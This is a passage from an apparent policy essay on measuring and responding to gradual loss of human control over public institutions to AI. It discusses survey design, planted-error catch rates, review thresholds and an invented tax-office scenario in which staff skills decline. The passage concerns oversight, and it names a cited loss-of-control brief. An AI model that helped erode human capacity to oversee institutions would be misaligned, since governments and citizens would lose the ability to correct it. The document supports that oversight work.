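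An annual update of this kind could work for AI because the full assessment would already have settled which figures matter and what they mean, leaving a small team to update them. Governments do not approve the climate updates line by line, which makes them quicker to produce but easier to ignore. The UN Panel could present an AI update to the General Assembly, which it may brief up to twice a year, according to its United Nations page. For the first few years, the update might consist mostly of blanks because nobody has collected the figures. Naming the countries with missing figures would still put some pressure on their governments to provide them.

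Short thematic briefs are faster still. The Panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September 2026 (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026), about two months after the attack. It released the text unedited so that leaders gathering in New York could read it. That speed depended on a well-known event, and a slow loss would not provide one. No single day in the tax office's ten years was news, so someone on the Panel would have to propose a brief without a headline to prompt it. Briefs may be more useful here for explaining a new figure, for example if catch rates fell in a dozen countries in one annual update.

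Statistical offices can also shorten C without spending more by spreading a survey over the year. Suppose an office interviews 12,000 firms every spring and finds that 20% let AI make some decisions without review. The margin of error is about 0.7 points. If it interviews 1,000 firms every month instead, each monthly figure has a margin of about 2.5 points, and a three-month average has one of 1.4. The office loses some precision but can see a sharp rise within a few months instead of a year, and it can still combine all 12,000 answers at the end of the year. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of American businesses already works roughly like this. Planted errors suit this method particularly well, because inspectors can plant two a week as easily as a hundred every March, and reviewers can't prepare for a known testing period.

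### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Even an up-to-date figure won't help if officials spend two years arguing about whether it is bad enough to act on. Governments could settle that in advance by agreeing, for instance, to start an independent review within 90 days if an office's catch rate drops below 80%, or if a drill finds that a payment system would fail within three days of losing its AI.

Some AI developers already use capability thresholds and have begun to restrict models that exceed them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside check. The thresholds concern what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, so they would not detect that a ministry's staff had forgotten how to do their work.

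There is a good case against making thresholds automatic, partly because random variation would cause false alarms. Suppose an office's true catch rate is 85%, the threshold is 80%, and inspectors plant 100 errors a quarter. The measured rate will fall below 80% about 7% of the time by chance, so an office with nothing wrong would set off a review in roughly one year out of four. Across thirty countries with one such office each, there would be about eight false alarms a year. Requiring two bad quarters in a row would cut them to about one every two years, but would delay a real alarm by another three months.

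Nobody knows where the thresholds should be, either. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical level of human influence as an open research question. A number chosen in a negotiation tends to become a target, and offices just on the safe side of it will feel no need to improve.

The record of automatic triggers elsewhere is poor. In 2009 several European governments had contracts that obliged them to buy influenza vaccine once the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It declared one because the virus had spread widely, but the illness was mild for most people, and governments were left with millions of doses. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds designed to release money for poor countries in an epidemic. Ebola then killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Powerful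 governments can also ignore a trigger. When France and Germany broke the European Union's limit on budget deficits, finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure in November 2003. Greece, under the same rule, reported deficits far smaller than the real ones.

In each of those cases, a number led directly to money or punishment. A threshold that only starts a review is much safer, because a false alarm takes up only a few weeks of inspectors' time and an office has less reason to cheat. It would also do less, since a government could shelve the review, though it could no longer claim that nobody had looked. I expect most of the benefit to come from this kind of threshold, together with a rule that the inspectors, not the office, decide when it has been crossed.

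### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts on AI now has to guess at much of what it needs to know, so it may ban useful tools or spend money on a problem that never arrives. If it waits for solid evidence, the problem may by then be impossible to reverse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the evidence dilemma, a term the AI Safety Report used earlier.

Suppose a country thinks there is a 30% chance that it is losing control of its public services to AI, and it can either limit AI now or wait a year for conclusive evidence. The limits would cost it 1 unit of income, and a permanent loss of control would cost it 10. If it acts now, it pays 1 whether or not there is a problem. If it waits, it pays nothing if there was no problem (70%). If there was one (30%), it still pays 1 for the limits, and they may come too late to prevent the permanent loss.

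If waiting has a 50% chance of making the loss permanent, its average cost is 0.3 × (1 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8, and the country should act now. If the chance is 10%, the average cost is 0.6, and the country should wait. Acting now and waiting cost the same when the chance is about 23%.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the limits would work, which nobody has shown. Still, the choice depended on how quickly the loss becomes permanent, while the country's estimate of the danger stayed at 30%. Withdrawal drills and tests of remaining skill give evidence about that speed. A government could use them to decide how long it can wait, well before it knows whether its citizens are losing influence.

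It can also look for steps that cost little if the alarm proves false, such as keeping a training college open with fewer students or starting a data series. The Panel thinks the dilemma is serious but not insurmountable, and it mostly suggests better measurement: harder tests, research into what happens inside models, and tracking of AI after release. It also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but few include any measure of their real-world effect. For some, the only measure is of inputs, such as how many officials attended a course. A government that acted early with one of these could wait years to learn whether it had achieved anything.

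### Warnings that nobody acts on

Governments can take years to act after a warning is published. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and the UN General Assembly decided that year to start negotiating a treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding limits on rich countries, was adopted in 1997 and came into force in 2005. If an automation share stood at 5% when the first warning appeared, and its odds doubled every 24 months, it would have reached about 90% in those 15 years. The response to ozone depletion was faster. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol was in force by January 1989. On the same assumptions, the share would have reached only 16% in that time.

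Those governments still had all their powers. A slow loss of control may weaken the institutions that have to respond to it, and measuring the decline more accurately does not help an institution that can no longer act. This is a harder objection to the project than any about lags. By the tenth year in the tax office, the minister would probably have received an assessment as a one-page summary written by the software it criticised. Her government might by then have depended on taxes from AI firms, and the 200 remaining staff could not have carried out a recommendation to assess returns by hand.

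The objection is weaker in the early years, when a warning is most useful. Institutions would not all decline at the same time, so a parliament that still reads its own papers could act on behalf of a ministry that does not. Published figures also reach people the government does not control. Courts have cited the IPCC's findings in climate rulings, and unions, opposition parties and neighbouring countries can all use worrying figures to press a government to act. None of this guarantees a response, especially if competition between countries drives the decline, because a government could believe every figure and still judge it too risky to slow down alone.

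Governments can also bind themselves while they still can. In the tax office's second year, parliament could have passed a law keeping the training college open until a drill showed that the office could assess a fifth of its returns by hand. The law would have cost almost nothing then, because the college was full and the assessors had not yet retired. A later parliament could have repealed it, but only in public and with a reason. By the fifth year, the same law would have meant paying for a college with no students, and the finance ministry would have opposed it.
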